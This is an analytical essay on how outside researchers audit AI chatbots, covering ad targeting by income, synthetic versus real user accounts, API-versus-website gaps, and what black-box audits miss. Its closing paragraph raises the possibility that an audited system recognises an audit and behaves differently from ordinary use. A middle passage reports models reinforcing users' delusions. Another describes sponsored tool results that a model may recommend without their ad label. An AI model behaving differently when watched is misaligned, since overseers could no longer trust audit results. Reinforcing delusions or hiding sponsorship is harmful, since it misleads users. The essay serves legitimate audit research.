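For an effect as large as the reported one, they probably are. A rough calculation is possible with the average of 40 ads per account. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to income, the number of ads varied between accounts with a standard deviation of 20. If an auditor split the accounts into a poorer and a richer half, the smallest significant difference would be about

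1.96 × 20 × √(1/45 + 1/46) ≈ 8 ads per account

If the two halves differed by $50,000 in median income, a multiplier of 0.36 would give the poorer accounts about 59 ads each and the richer ones about 21. That gap of 38 is far above the threshold, which would rise only to about 21 even if half of the accounts had received no ads because OpenAI had not yet added them to its test.

This calculation treats each account as independent, which may overstate the effective sample size. If several accounts represented the same neighbourhood, they shared its peculiarities, so the number of neighbourhoods matters more than the number of accounts. With three poor neighbourhoods and three rich ones, for example, there would be only 20 ways to assign the labels "poor" and "rich", so a one-sided permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.05.

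The result for race is much less informative, and the researchers say their sample was too small for firm conclusions. A comparison of two groups of 23 accounts, with the same standard deviation of 20, would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a real gap of ten ads per account.

Two groups can also get equal numbers of ads for very different things. In AdFisher's gender experiment, the important difference was in who saw the ads for executive jobs, which a count of all ads would not have shown. An audit of individual advertisers in ChatGPT would need far more data, since these 191 advertisers averaged only 19 ads each across all the accounts.

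### Why might poorer accounts get more ads?

Communicate Online lists differences in the types of conversations as one possible explanation, and it does not say whether the prompts were identical across accounts. However, the totals work out to about four conversations per prompt per account, so each account may have sent the full list of prompts about four times.

If the prompts did differ, that could have greatly affected how often ads appeared. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, a June 2026 analysis by a marketing company, found ads in 17.8 percent of responses about home and garden and 6.7 percent of those about games. The odds ratio for games relative to home and garden is 0.33, close to the 0.36 for a $50,000 difference in income.

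But topics like these could explain the whole effect only if poorer accounts asked almost entirely about homes and gardens, and richer ones almost entirely about games. With a milder difference, such as 60 percent home and garden for one group and 40 percent for the other, the odds ratio would be only 0.81. Individual prompts probably vary more than broad topics do, so they could explain more of the effect than topics can. They still seem unlikely to explain all of it unless the researchers wrote quite different questions for rich and poor accounts.

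Location is harder to rule out. ChatGPT can't infer the median income of a user's neighbourhood unless it can work out where the user lives or the user reveals something related to income. If the accounts signalled income through their location, the income groups also differed in every other way that those places differ. Poorer neighbourhoods may be in different regions, with different shops and advertisers. A chain that operates mainly in poorer states could produce an income effect without anyone considering income.

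Imana and colleagues handled a similar problem on Facebook by rerunning their ads with the areas reversed. An auditor of ChatGPT could separate the effects of location and income by varying them independently. In each neighbourhood, half of the accounts would mention in a chat that the user earns $35,000, and the other half would mention $150,000. If the number of ads varied by neighbourhood but not by stated income, the auditor could rule out stated income as the cause.

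The advertisers may also have wanted poorer customers. A discount shop or a lender could describe conversations that poorer people are more likely to have, and ChatGPT would then have more ads suited to them. This explanation requires that the accounts' conversations or stored profiles differed in some relevant way. If it is correct, the advertisers would be at least partly responsible, even though OpenAI's software did the matching.

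Competition between advertisers is a less obvious explanation here than it was on Facebook. Ali and colleagues showed that the market alone can skew the audience of a particular ad. But when an advertiser loses an auction, the user normally sees a rival's ad instead of none. The auction could change the total number of ads only if it ended without a winner more often for richer accounts, perhaps because no ad was relevant enough.

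OpenAI might also choose to show some people more ads than others, for example to make up for earning less per ad from them. There is some evidence of this pattern elsewhere. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which privacy-conscious users, who are arguably worth less to advertisers, got many more ads than others.

The researchers' own audit of TikTok is the closest comparison to the ChatGPT result. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so the researchers used phone price as a stand-in for income. In the spring of 2026 they ran 24 accounts on 12 phones costing between $80 and about $1,000. The accounts all liked, commented and shared in the same pattern, but varied in age, gender and phone. The most expensive phone got the smallest share of ads, and the cheapest got the largest discounts.

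The direction matches the result for ChatGPT, though the researchers claim only "some evidence" that price affects the number of ads, and phones differ in more than price. In a separate experiment with 32 accounts, Sabri and colleagues found that liking and sharing videos raised the share of ads to as much as 37.6 percent, compared with 29.4 percent overall. If ChatGPT also responds to behaviour, an auditor who lets rich and poor accounts behave differently could easily confuse the effects of wealth and behaviour.

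Among real users, poorer people probably see more ads in ChatGPT regardless of how ads are targeted, because they are less likely to pay for a plan without ads. The audit covers the free and low-cost tiers (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*), so the income effect it found would add to that difference.

### What advertisers can do

An auditor can learn more about targeting by buying ads. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, October 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT. Both ads warned users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats and linked to the site's article about it. In the context hints, 404 Media asked for people interested in privacy, ChatGPT's privacy, or current technology and AI.

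404 Media also found that OpenAI lets advertisers upload lists of people's email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then target or exclude those users. Advertisers can upload email addresses and phone numbers either as plain text or hashed (converted into a code that hides the original). When Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes the plain-text ones on arrival, as Meta does, the company did not answer directly, but said it deletes the files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

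Cox reports that a list needs at least 25,000 entries before an advertiser can use it to target people. OpenAI's reply refers to 25,000 matched users, which is stricter, because if only half of the people on a list used ChatGPT with the listed address, the advertiser would need 50,000 entries. Advertisers can use shorter lists only to exclude people. OpenAI added that being on a list is not enough to make an ad appear.

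Cox acknowledges that this kind of targeting is common in online advertising, but synthetic accounts are likely to miss it because a newly created email address is very unlikely to be on a shop's customer list. Uploaded lists therefore probably cannot explain the income effect that Lurie and colleagues found, and their audit could not have detected any difference that such lists cause among real users. A person who has given the same email address to a bank, a pharmacy and a dozen shops may see ads quite different from those shown to a synthetic account with the same age, neighbourhood and chats.

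### Ads that reach the model before the user

Lurie and colleagues counted ads that ChatGPT shows users below its answers. Some ads instead reach an assistant through outside tools, such as a hotel search, which many assistants can call using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool sends back text that the model uses to write its answer, and the tool's operator can put ads in that text.

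*Ads for Agents* (2026) measured this by sending queries directly to public MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. Few of the 79,892 servers that returned usable responses served ads, but the researchers verified 6,499 ad links. The servers' operators inserted most of the ads themselves. About 65 percent of the links hid their destination, for example behind a redirect on the operator's own site. EasyList, a standard list that browsers use to block ads, matched only 4.5 percent of them.

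The ads changed with the topic of the query. The experiment cannot show whether they also depend on the user, because the researchers used no accounts and sent only fixed queries. But personal information could easily reach these servers, because an assistant fills in each tool request from the conversation and may include the user's location or preferences.

If a tool returns a list of hotels with one marked as sponsored, the model may recommend that hotel and leave out the label, so the user would see an ordinary recommendation. An auditor who counts only the labelled ads below an answer would miss this. *Ads for Agents* proposes that tools mark each paid item in a standard field, so that the assistant's software can show the label even if the model omits it. An auditor could also use that field to check which recommendations began as ads.

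### Testing the personalisation setting

An auditor can test the ad personalisation setting much as AdFisher tested Google's settings page. The auditor needs to vary both the setting and some detail of the profile, because switching off personalisation may have no visible effect on an account with no information to base it on.

She could randomly divide new accounts into four groups. She would use two groups for several conversations about camping and the other two for conversations of the same length about chess, then turn personalisation off in one group of each pair. A few days later, she would ask the same questions about everyday purchases from every account, without mentioning camping, and count the camping ads.

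| Earlier chats | Personalisation | Camping ads if the setting works |
|---|---|---|
| Camping | On | More |
| Chess | On | Few |
| Camping | Off | Few |
| Chess | Off | Few |

If the camping accounts get more camping ads than the chess accounts even with the setting off, earlier chats still affect the ads. That would refute a claim that turning the setting off stops all use of past chats. Before she starts, she should check that camping ads appear when someone asks about tents. Otherwise, she could learn little from equal numbers of camping ads in all four groups.

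The experiment would need many accounts because any one type of ad is rare. If camping ads appeared in 3 percent of conversations in the first group and 1 percent in the others, detecting that difference with 80 percent probability would take about 760 independent conversations per group. With 25 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.1 between conversations in the same account, that means about 104 accounts per group, or 416 in total. If the correlation were only 0.02, the experiment would need about 45 per group, or 180 in total. Both totals are larger than the 91 accounts in the first audit.

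### Buying paired ads

An auditor could run paired ads, such as a job ad and a neutral ad, to test whether OpenAI's software steers one of them towards a particular group. The main obstacle is that the auditor needs to know which group saw each ad, but OpenAI gives advertisers only aggregate results.

Uploaded lists offer a way around this. From public voter records, an auditor could build one list of Black voters and another of white voters, each with at least 25,000 matched users. She would run both ads to both lists as four separate campaigns. She could then calculate

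relative delivery = (job ad views ÷ neutral ad views, list A) / (job ad views ÷ neutral ad views, list B)

A value near 1 means no sign of steering. If the job ad got 600 views on list A and 400 on list B, while the neutral ad got 500 on each, the value would be 1.5. The calculation uses only the total views for each campaign, so OpenAI would not have to report anyone's race.

If each campaign spends its $20, all four may end up with similar numbers of views, and any steering would show up in the price instead. The auditor should set equal bids and budgets large enough that no campaign runs out, or compare the cost per view. She should also draw both lists from the same areas, or repeat the test with the areas reversed. She would be giving OpenAI the personal details of tens of thousands of people who never agreed to take part, which an ethics board may not accept even if OpenAI deletes the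 files within a day.

### Do ads change the answers?

OpenAI says its ads "don't change ChatGPT answers". The study that Search Engine Land reports gives some support for this. ChatGPT named the advertised brand in only 4.44 percent of the answers above an ad, and cited 3.63 percent of advertisers as sources. But these figures have no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the brands would have appeared more or less often without the ads.

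Comparing answers with and without ads would not show whether ads affect answers either. ChatGPT may choose an ad for a camera company because the conversation already mentions that company, in which case the answer affects the ad rather than the reverse.

An auditor who buys the ad can avoid this problem, because she controls when it runs. She could get a small company's permission to advertise its product, pick five days out of ten at random, and run the ad only on those days. On all ten days, a set of accounts would ask the same questions, and she would count how often the answers recommend the product. There are 252 ways to choose the five days, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004 if she predicts that the ad will increase recommendations.

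She should count every answer, including those with no ad below them, because dropping them would bring back the original problem. If recommendations rose reliably on the days the campaign ran, that would refute OpenAI's claim for this product. If they did not, the experiment could still have missed a small effect, or one that exists only for advertisers who spend far more than a researcher can.

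## Do synthetic users get what real users get?

In Lurie and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT, accounts that represented poorer users got more ads. We can't infer from this how many more ads real poorer users get. An experiment with synthetic accounts can prove that a profile changes the output, but it can't show by itself how often this happens to real users, because that depends on what the system has stored about them.

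Real profiles vary a lot. In Dash's collection of donated ChatGPT histories, 15 of the 80 people had no stored memories, while the other 65 had about 32 each. If an audit plants one fact in every account, its accounts don't resemble those of either group.

### 800 users ask the same questions

In a 2025 field evaluation, Wang and colleagues paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to enter 13 prompts in their own accounts. They recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. Each participant logged in, pasted each prompt into a new chat, and copied the answer into a survey.

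They compared the results with answers obtained through the API, the channel that lets a program query a model directly. These API calls were stateless, meaning that the model received the prompt and nothing else. The researchers also tried adding three kinds of synthetic profile to the API calls:

- **Random history:** a conversation picked at random from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
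- **Relevant history:** a WildChat conversation close in meaning to the prompt.
- **Written description:** a sentence about who the user is, such as a village mayor, plus five facts, such as having eight grandchildren.

Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the API's answers but 35 percent of the answers real users got, and Patagonia appeared in 91 percent and 37 percent. For all nine prompts, the answers real users got were more varied than the API's by all three of the researchers' measures, including entropy.

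Neither kind of history made the API answers as varied as the answers real users got. The written description came closest, but sometimes produced more variety than real users saw.

The other four prompts came from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. One was a medical question with four possible answers. Real users as a group received all four answers, and the written description was the only synthetic profile that produced a similar range. But the researchers had chosen questions on which even the API's answers varied, so these prompts can't be used to measure how often a profile changes a factual answer.

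The researchers tested how much a profile could change a whole benchmark score by running 514 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for ten simulated users with random histories and ten with written descriptions. Scores varied more across these users than across repeated API runs without a profile. For Gemini, every simulated user scored below the worst of those runs. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, where the top two were 0.6 points apart. The researchers did not run the full test with real users because it would have cost too much, so these results describe only synthetic profiles.

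Wang and colleagues also report that on 23 percent of the questions, random histories led GPT-4o mini to at least one answer that had not appeared in ten plain API calls. Some of this is chance. An answer with a 5 percent probability on each call has a 24 percent chance of being missing from one set of ten calls and present in the next. A second set of ten plain calls would have shown how many new answers to expect by chance.

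### Who finished the survey?

Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, half dropped out. Some were reluctant to create or log in to a chatbot account, and others found the chatbot too slow. The people who finished may therefore differ from typical users, but this can't explain the result for Tesla. Even if the chatbots had recommended Tesla to everyone who dropped out, the overall share would have been only about 68 percent, far below the API's 93 percent. If they had recommended it to none of them, the share would have been about 17 percent.

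The survey may also have changed the profiles it was meant to observe. The researchers told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions. Some participants ignored the instruction to start new chats, and four of the 32 usable chat links the researchers checked contained earlier messages.

The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both small and now old. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current assistants, which have more elaborate memory.

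### How much of the gap comes from the product?

Profiles may not explain the whole difference between 93 and 35 percent. A chatbot's website also adds the company's instructions to each request, may search the web, and may know roughly where the user is. Testing new, empty accounts on the same websites would have separated the effect of the product from that of the profile, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

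Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) later isolated the product's effect on newer models in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. The lead author is a different Wang, but Ho and Koyejo worked on both studies. Between March and May 2026, the team tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by sending the same benchmark questions through the API and the website within seconds of each other, with memory and chat history off. Accuracy was lower on the website for all seven, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

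Individual gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is asking, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on the website than through the API. The choice between API and website can also change which model scores higher. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but lost by 0.7 on the website.

The researchers tried to recreate the website's behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API calls. The answers became about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average absolute gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers can't say what causes the gap, partly because they can't confirm that the website and the API run exactly the same model.

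An auditor also can't correct API results by adding a fixed amount, because the gap between the API and the website differs between models. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on ChatGPT's website. For GPT-5, the website was somewhat worse than the API. One API model also reversed its behaviour within two months. Researchers can imitate some of a chatbot's settings through the API, but *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health questions, points out that companies don't document all of them.

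An API experiment can still show that a model responds to a profile, since both groups of requests go through the same channel. But on the website, the company's software decides which stored facts reach the model. If it leaves out the user's age when the question is about a parking fine, an effect of age found through the API may never occur on the website.

### Real histories and invented ones

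In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US students used a study chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which users of a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They measured how often the models failed to suggest any wrongdoing.

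Each model answered with no history, with a participant's actual chats, and with a short memory profile distilled from those chats. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | No history | Change with real chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
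| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, the summary of a person's chats had a much larger effect than the chats themselves. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the summary, matters more than what the summary contains. This may also be why written descriptions produced more variety than histories in the 2025 field evaluation. An auditor who gives a model a written description could easily overestimate the effect on a user whose assistant draws on raw chats.

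The researchers also tried unrelated, impersonal conversations of the same length. These raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9, so more than half of the effect of real chats on those two models may have nothing to do with the user. The figures for Llama are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 38 percent of the real histories, for which its output was gibberish.

GPT-5.1 was the newest of the five models, and its results are a reason not to assume that effects found on older models persist. But they come from only one model and ten questions.

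*Biased or Personalized?* (Entezami and Endres, 2026) used both synthetic and real users. Entezami and Endres had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generate 800 websites for 20 personas who differed only in name and age, with memory off. Personal websites for older users were more likely to include a photo gallery, and online shops for women had fewer files and less JavaScript. Then 20 people built personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts.

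The second part did not show whether the same effects occur in ordinary use, because its participants were all between 19 and 36, while the older personas were 66 to 75. In the interviews, participants mostly associated personalisation with a website's content, although the experiment had also found differences in design and code. Asking users whether an assistant treats them differently would therefore probably miss such effects.

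### Does the right user get the right answer?

The measures of variety in the 2025 field evaluation would not change if a car enthusiast and a hiker swapped recommendations. So a set of synthetic profiles can match the variety of real users' answers even if no profile gets what a similar person would get.

Varied answers also don't necessarily suit the people who receive them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that drew on personal memories with answers that did not. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the one without in 41.9 percent, and rated the rest about the same. When the prompt pushed the model to personalise more, they preferred the answer without memory 49.3 percent of the time. People more often preferred the answers with memory from GPT and Claude, but the answers without memory from Gemini.

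Models don't yet seem able to judge which answer suits a user, though using them would be cheaper. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four model judges tried to predict whether users would be satisfied with parts of a personalised research report. None did better than always guessing the more common outcome. *PRISM-X* (2026) repeated an experiment on real people, this time with GPT-4o simulating the users, and concluded that the simulated users were not yet a substitute for real ones.

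### Audits of ads with real people

Ad researchers have tested how well ads suit people by showing them ads meant for someone else. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, paid 244 people to use a browser extension for two weeks. In the first week, it recorded the ads each person saw. In the second, it replaced each person's ads with those meant for a randomly assigned partner in the study.

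People found their own ads more interesting and clicked on them more. But by the end of the week, they responded better to their partner's ads than they had before seeing them regularly. Lam and colleagues think much of the apparent benefit of targeting may come from repeated exposure.

Everyone in the study had agreed to let researchers record and replace their ads. People who guard their privacy would probably refuse, and they may get different ads. The extension also couldn't record ads in phone apps.

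In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested an ad setting with real users. Facebook tells people they will get fewer ads about a topic if they choose to "See less" of it. The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users on Prolific and assigned each one a topic, either parenting or body weight. They asked a random half to mark "See less" for their topic, and 74 people did so. Participants sent in seven or eight ads in each of three rounds, about a week apart. The table shows the average share of ads related to the topic, with partly related ads counting as half.

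| Topic | Group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Control | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight | Marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight | Control | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The study shows that the setting falls well short of removing a topic, but Castleman and Korolova's conclusion that it is ineffective is too strong. Although the differences between the groups were not significant, the study had so few ads per person that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. On both topics, the people who marked "See less" started with slightly more related ads than the control group and ended up with fewer.

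About three-quarters of the participants were women, and most were under 50. The profiles were also not entirely natural, because 141 of the 201 participants saw no ads on their topic at first and the researchers asked them to visit relevant advertisers' websites.

The largest of these audits changed nothing. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, analysed 435,314 Facebook ads that 891 Australian volunteers had seen between 2021 and 2023. A browser plug-in collected the ads, and the volunteers reported their age, income, education and politics. The analysis compared how often different groups saw gambling ads, holding their other characteristics constant:

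- Men saw them 2.25 times as often as women.
- People who had not finished secondary school saw them 2.48 times as often as those with a bachelor's degree.
- Unemployed people looking for work saw them 2.89 times as often as full-time workers.

The last figure is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 6.3) because it is based on 34 unemployed people. There was no sign that disadvantaged groups missed out on ads for education and careers.

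These results show what the volunteers saw, but not whether Facebook, the advertisers or the volunteers' own browsing caused the differences.

The volunteers were also far from typical. About 62 percent were men, 76 percent had a degree, and only 3 percent (28 people) supported the Liberal and National parties, Australia's main conservative group. An auditor can correct for this by giving under-represented people more weight, but the estimates become less precise. With weights w, the sample is worth roughly this many equally weighted people:

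effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the conservative share should be 35 percent (a figure chosen for illustration), each of the 28 conservatives needs a weight of about 11.1 and everyone else about 0.67. With those weights, the 891 volunteers give about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 206. Weighting also can't correct for traits the survey didn't ask about, such as willingness to install the plug-in.

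### What each kind of audit is good for

| | Synthetic accounts | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The researcher sets the whole profile and assigns it at random | The researcher can randomise a setting or swap ads, but can't assign someone's age or past |
| Realism | A short, invented history that the platform may recognise as fake | A real history, but only from people willing to take part |
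| Cost | Setting up accounts, then little for each extra question | Payment for each person, with many dropping out |
| Privacy | Little risk if the history is invented | Answers, ads and memories can reveal sensitive facts |

Real users cost more partly because many never produce usable data. Jain and colleagues paid $75 to each person who completed the study. Fifty people signed up, but only 38 passed every stage. The researchers could reuse those 38 histories with five models, which they could not have done if each participant had just pasted in questions.

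The privacy risk is greater than it may look, because ads can reveal a lot about a person even without a name attached. Chen, Tag and colleagues gave the volunteers' ads to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which inferred their gender, education, employment and party preference about as well as human judges, or better, at less than a hundredth of the cost. Donated chats are more revealing than ads and may include facts about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

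A platform can run a realistic, controlled experiment by randomly changing what its own users see. Morosini and colleagues note that such experiments provide the strongest evidence on feeds, but they are rare and depend on the company's willingness to run them.

### Using real users to calibrate synthetic ones

Outsiders can get some of the same benefits by copying real profiles into synthetic accounts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this on YouTube with accounts that replayed real viewing histories drawn from a panel of 87,988 Americans. About 66 percent of the histories they sampled were centrist and only 1.12 percent were dominated by far-right videos, so the audit had to over-represent the far-right histories.

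Both sources were necessary. Only the panel could show which watch histories are common, because it recorded what people watched. It did not record what YouTube recommended to them, so the recommendations had to come from the synthetic accounts.

An auditor could study an AI assistant in a similar way. Suppose she again wants to know whether it more often advises older users to pay for help. She recruits several hundred users of different ages, has them put her questions to the assistant from their own accounts, and invites them to donate the memories it has stored about them. Wang and colleagues made this donation optional and offered a 40-cent bonus for it.

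The donated data show what facts an assistant typically stores and how it learns them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) matched each memory entry in users' exported ChatGPT files with the message just before it. Most entries in Dash's data did not follow a request to remember something, so the auditor should usually mention a fact in ordinary conversation rather than tell the assistant to save it. To protect the donors, she can write new conversations with similar features instead of copying theirs.

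She then needs to check that each synthetic account behaves like the person it imitates. Let aᵢ be person i's answer to a question, bᵢ the answer from the account modelled on that person, and s the similarity of two answers. The match is

M = average of s(aᵢ, bᵢ) − average of s(aᵢ, bⱼ) for i ≠ j

If the accounts reproduce only the overall variety of answers, an account's answer will be no closer to its own person's answer than to a stranger's, and M will be about zero. The auditor can get a p-value by reshuffling which account belongs to which person. She should also have some participants ask the same question twice, because an account can't be expected to match a person's answer better than the person's own second attempt does.

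Once the accounts pass this test, she can use them to look for causes. She makes two copies of each account, changes the age in one of them, and measures the effect separately for each type of profile. The average effect across users is

average effect = Σ wₖ Δₖ

where wₖ is the share of real users with profile type k, and Δₖ is the effect measured in synthetic accounts of that type. The numbers below are invented.

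| What the assistant knows about the user's age | Share of users | Effect on advice to pay for help | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact age in memory | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| Hints in past chats | 30% | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| Nothing | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

The average effect across all users is 3.2 points. An audit that planted the exact age in every account would have found 10 points, which is about three times the average and correct for only a fifth of users.

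The shares come from people who agreed to donate their data, so they may be wrong for everyone else. The auditor can at least recalculate the average with other plausible shares. If 40 percent of users had their exact age in memory and 30 percent had left hints, the average would be 5.2 points.

She can't change the participants' ages to check her estimate, but she can change their memory setting. Each participant could ask a question twice, once with memory on and once with it off, in random order, and she would do the same in the synthetic accounts. If turning memory off changes the answers real users get much more than the answers the synthetic accounts get, the synthetic accounts are missing something that matters, and she should improve them before reporting an average effect.

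## What stays hidden from an outside auditor, and what access does the law give?

Suppose an assistant infers from a user's chats that she is pregnant and stores this. If pregnancy is irrelevant to all 25 of the auditor's questions, accounts with and without that note will get the same answers. The auditor will correctly report no profiling effect, but the company still has the information and could start using it at any time, for example to choose ads. More realistic accounts wouldn't help, because an experiment on outputs can only detect information that changes those outputs.

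### What outputs leave out

The reason for a difference is also hard to see from outside. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of the problem only in 2021, from a whistleblower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) suggests that an earlier audit of how Facebook trained the system might have made the company justify that choice. An outsider with synthetic accounts could have found that the feed favoured posts that make people angry, but not what the multiplier was or whether anyone intended the result. Under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent.

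Asking a platform for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal them. Facebook, for instance, has a button that tells users why they are seeing an ad. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such explanations to those of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes, for example. They prove that a user who gets one decision and one explanation from a remote service can't rule out that the service relied on a trait it didn't mention.

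A paired test can expose a bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but blames their white shoes. If someone with a different skin colour gets in wearing the same shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that whenever a hidden trait affects decisions, at least one such pair must exist, but the auditor still has to find it.

That can take many attempts. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk from data on 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped traits between real profiles. Changing the age altered 1.40 percent of the predictions, and changing the field for sex and marital status altered 0.27 percent. If a share p of pairs reveals the effect, the number of random pairs needed for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one is

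n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This gives about 330 pairs for age and 1,700 for sex and marital status. (The paper's own figures are somewhat higher, at 368 and 2,555.)

Those profiles had only 24 features. An assistant accepts any text, so an auditor can try only a tiny part of what users might write. If an assistant treats older people worse only when they mention a bankruptcy, the audit will miss it unless the auditor thinks to mention one in the tests.

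### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that gaps like these call for two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a prompt). Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, covers the material around the model, such as code, documents, training data and the company's own test results.

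In one of their examples, an auditor suspects that a model panders to users' politics. From outputs alone, she can only collect cases in which it did or did not pander. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If she can't, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics at all. That would be much better evidence about how the model handles untested questions than any number of even-handed answers.

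The test is less useful if the classifier succeeds, because a model may encode a user's politics without this affecting its answer. A classifier can also fail because it is too simple. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

An auditor of an assistant often needs information that isn't in the model's weights. The company stores what it has recorded about each user separately, and its software passes some of it to the model with each question. White-box access to the model would therefore not show her whether the company has a note about the pregnancy or when that note might matter. For the first she needs the company's records, and for the second she needs the rules for choosing which memories to pass on.

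Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. If an assistant gives older users vaguer answers about medicines, the cause may be the model or a filter that checks its answers. The auditor can report the difference without knowing which is responsible, but the company can't fix it properly until someone finds out.

### The case for testing from outside

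The main practical advantage of an outside test is that the company doesn't have to agree to it. Researchers used AdFisher to test Google, and Morosini and colleagues tested X, without an invitation from either company. Morosini and colleagues point out that companies rarely let outsiders see the internals of their algorithms. Even the external audits that AI companies had volunteered for by early 2024 relied mainly on inputs and outputs, as far as Casper and colleagues could tell. If regulators accepted only audits with access to a system's internals, they might receive very few.

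An outside test also examines the product that people use. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting every component. The API is a poor guide to that product, and the weights alone are probably worse. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that a chatbot's API and its ordinary interface differ even in the sources they display.

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should get black-box access as a minimum. They also go through what an auditor could learn from other kinds of access:

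| Access | What an auditor can learn | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished system | Whether the output changes when one trait changes | Why it changes, or what anyone intended |
| Training data | Whether some groups are rare or missing | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developers rewarded | How the finished model behaves |
| Design without the weights | Which parts and inputs the system has | How those parts behave after training |
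| Weights | What happens inside the model | How the developers made their decisions |

A system's design can still be informative. When X published the design of its feed, outsiders learned that about half of the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user followed. But developers can use the same data or design to produce models that behave quite differently, so auditors still need to query the model even when they know both.

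The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes not enough, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. For example, an auditor would have to see the software and the records to come close to confirming Microsoft's claim about how it designed Copilot.

### Who has to prove what?

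How much access a company offers may depend on what the auditor presumes when the evidence is unclear. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. City rules require the audit to use enough data to be "statistically significant", but don't specify which hypothesis the auditor should test. If the auditor presumes that the software complies until shown otherwise, the employer does best by handing over as little data as possible, whereas a presumption that it doesn't comply means the employer has to supply enough data to clear itself.

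Suppose a law allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between older and younger users (the numbers here are invented). An audit estimates the gap at two points, with a standard error of two, so the upper 95 percent limit is 2 + 1.645 × 2, or about 5.3 points. The company passes if the auditor presumes compliance, because nothing shows that the gap exceeds five points, but fails if she presumes a violation, because the gap might exceed five. Four times as much data would halve the standard error. If the estimate stayed at two, the upper limit would fall to about 3.6, and the company would pass under either rule.

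Presuming a violation therefore gives the company a reason to cooperate. This presumption would be hard on a small firm with too few users to produce a precise estimate, so it seems better suited to companies the size of OpenAI or Meta.

### When a company recognises the audit

A company that can recognise an audit could treat it differently from ordinary use, so the results may not show how the system behaves in practice. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour, and they themselves list manipulation as a problem for future work. Regulators are especially exposed because they usually have to announce an audit in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025).

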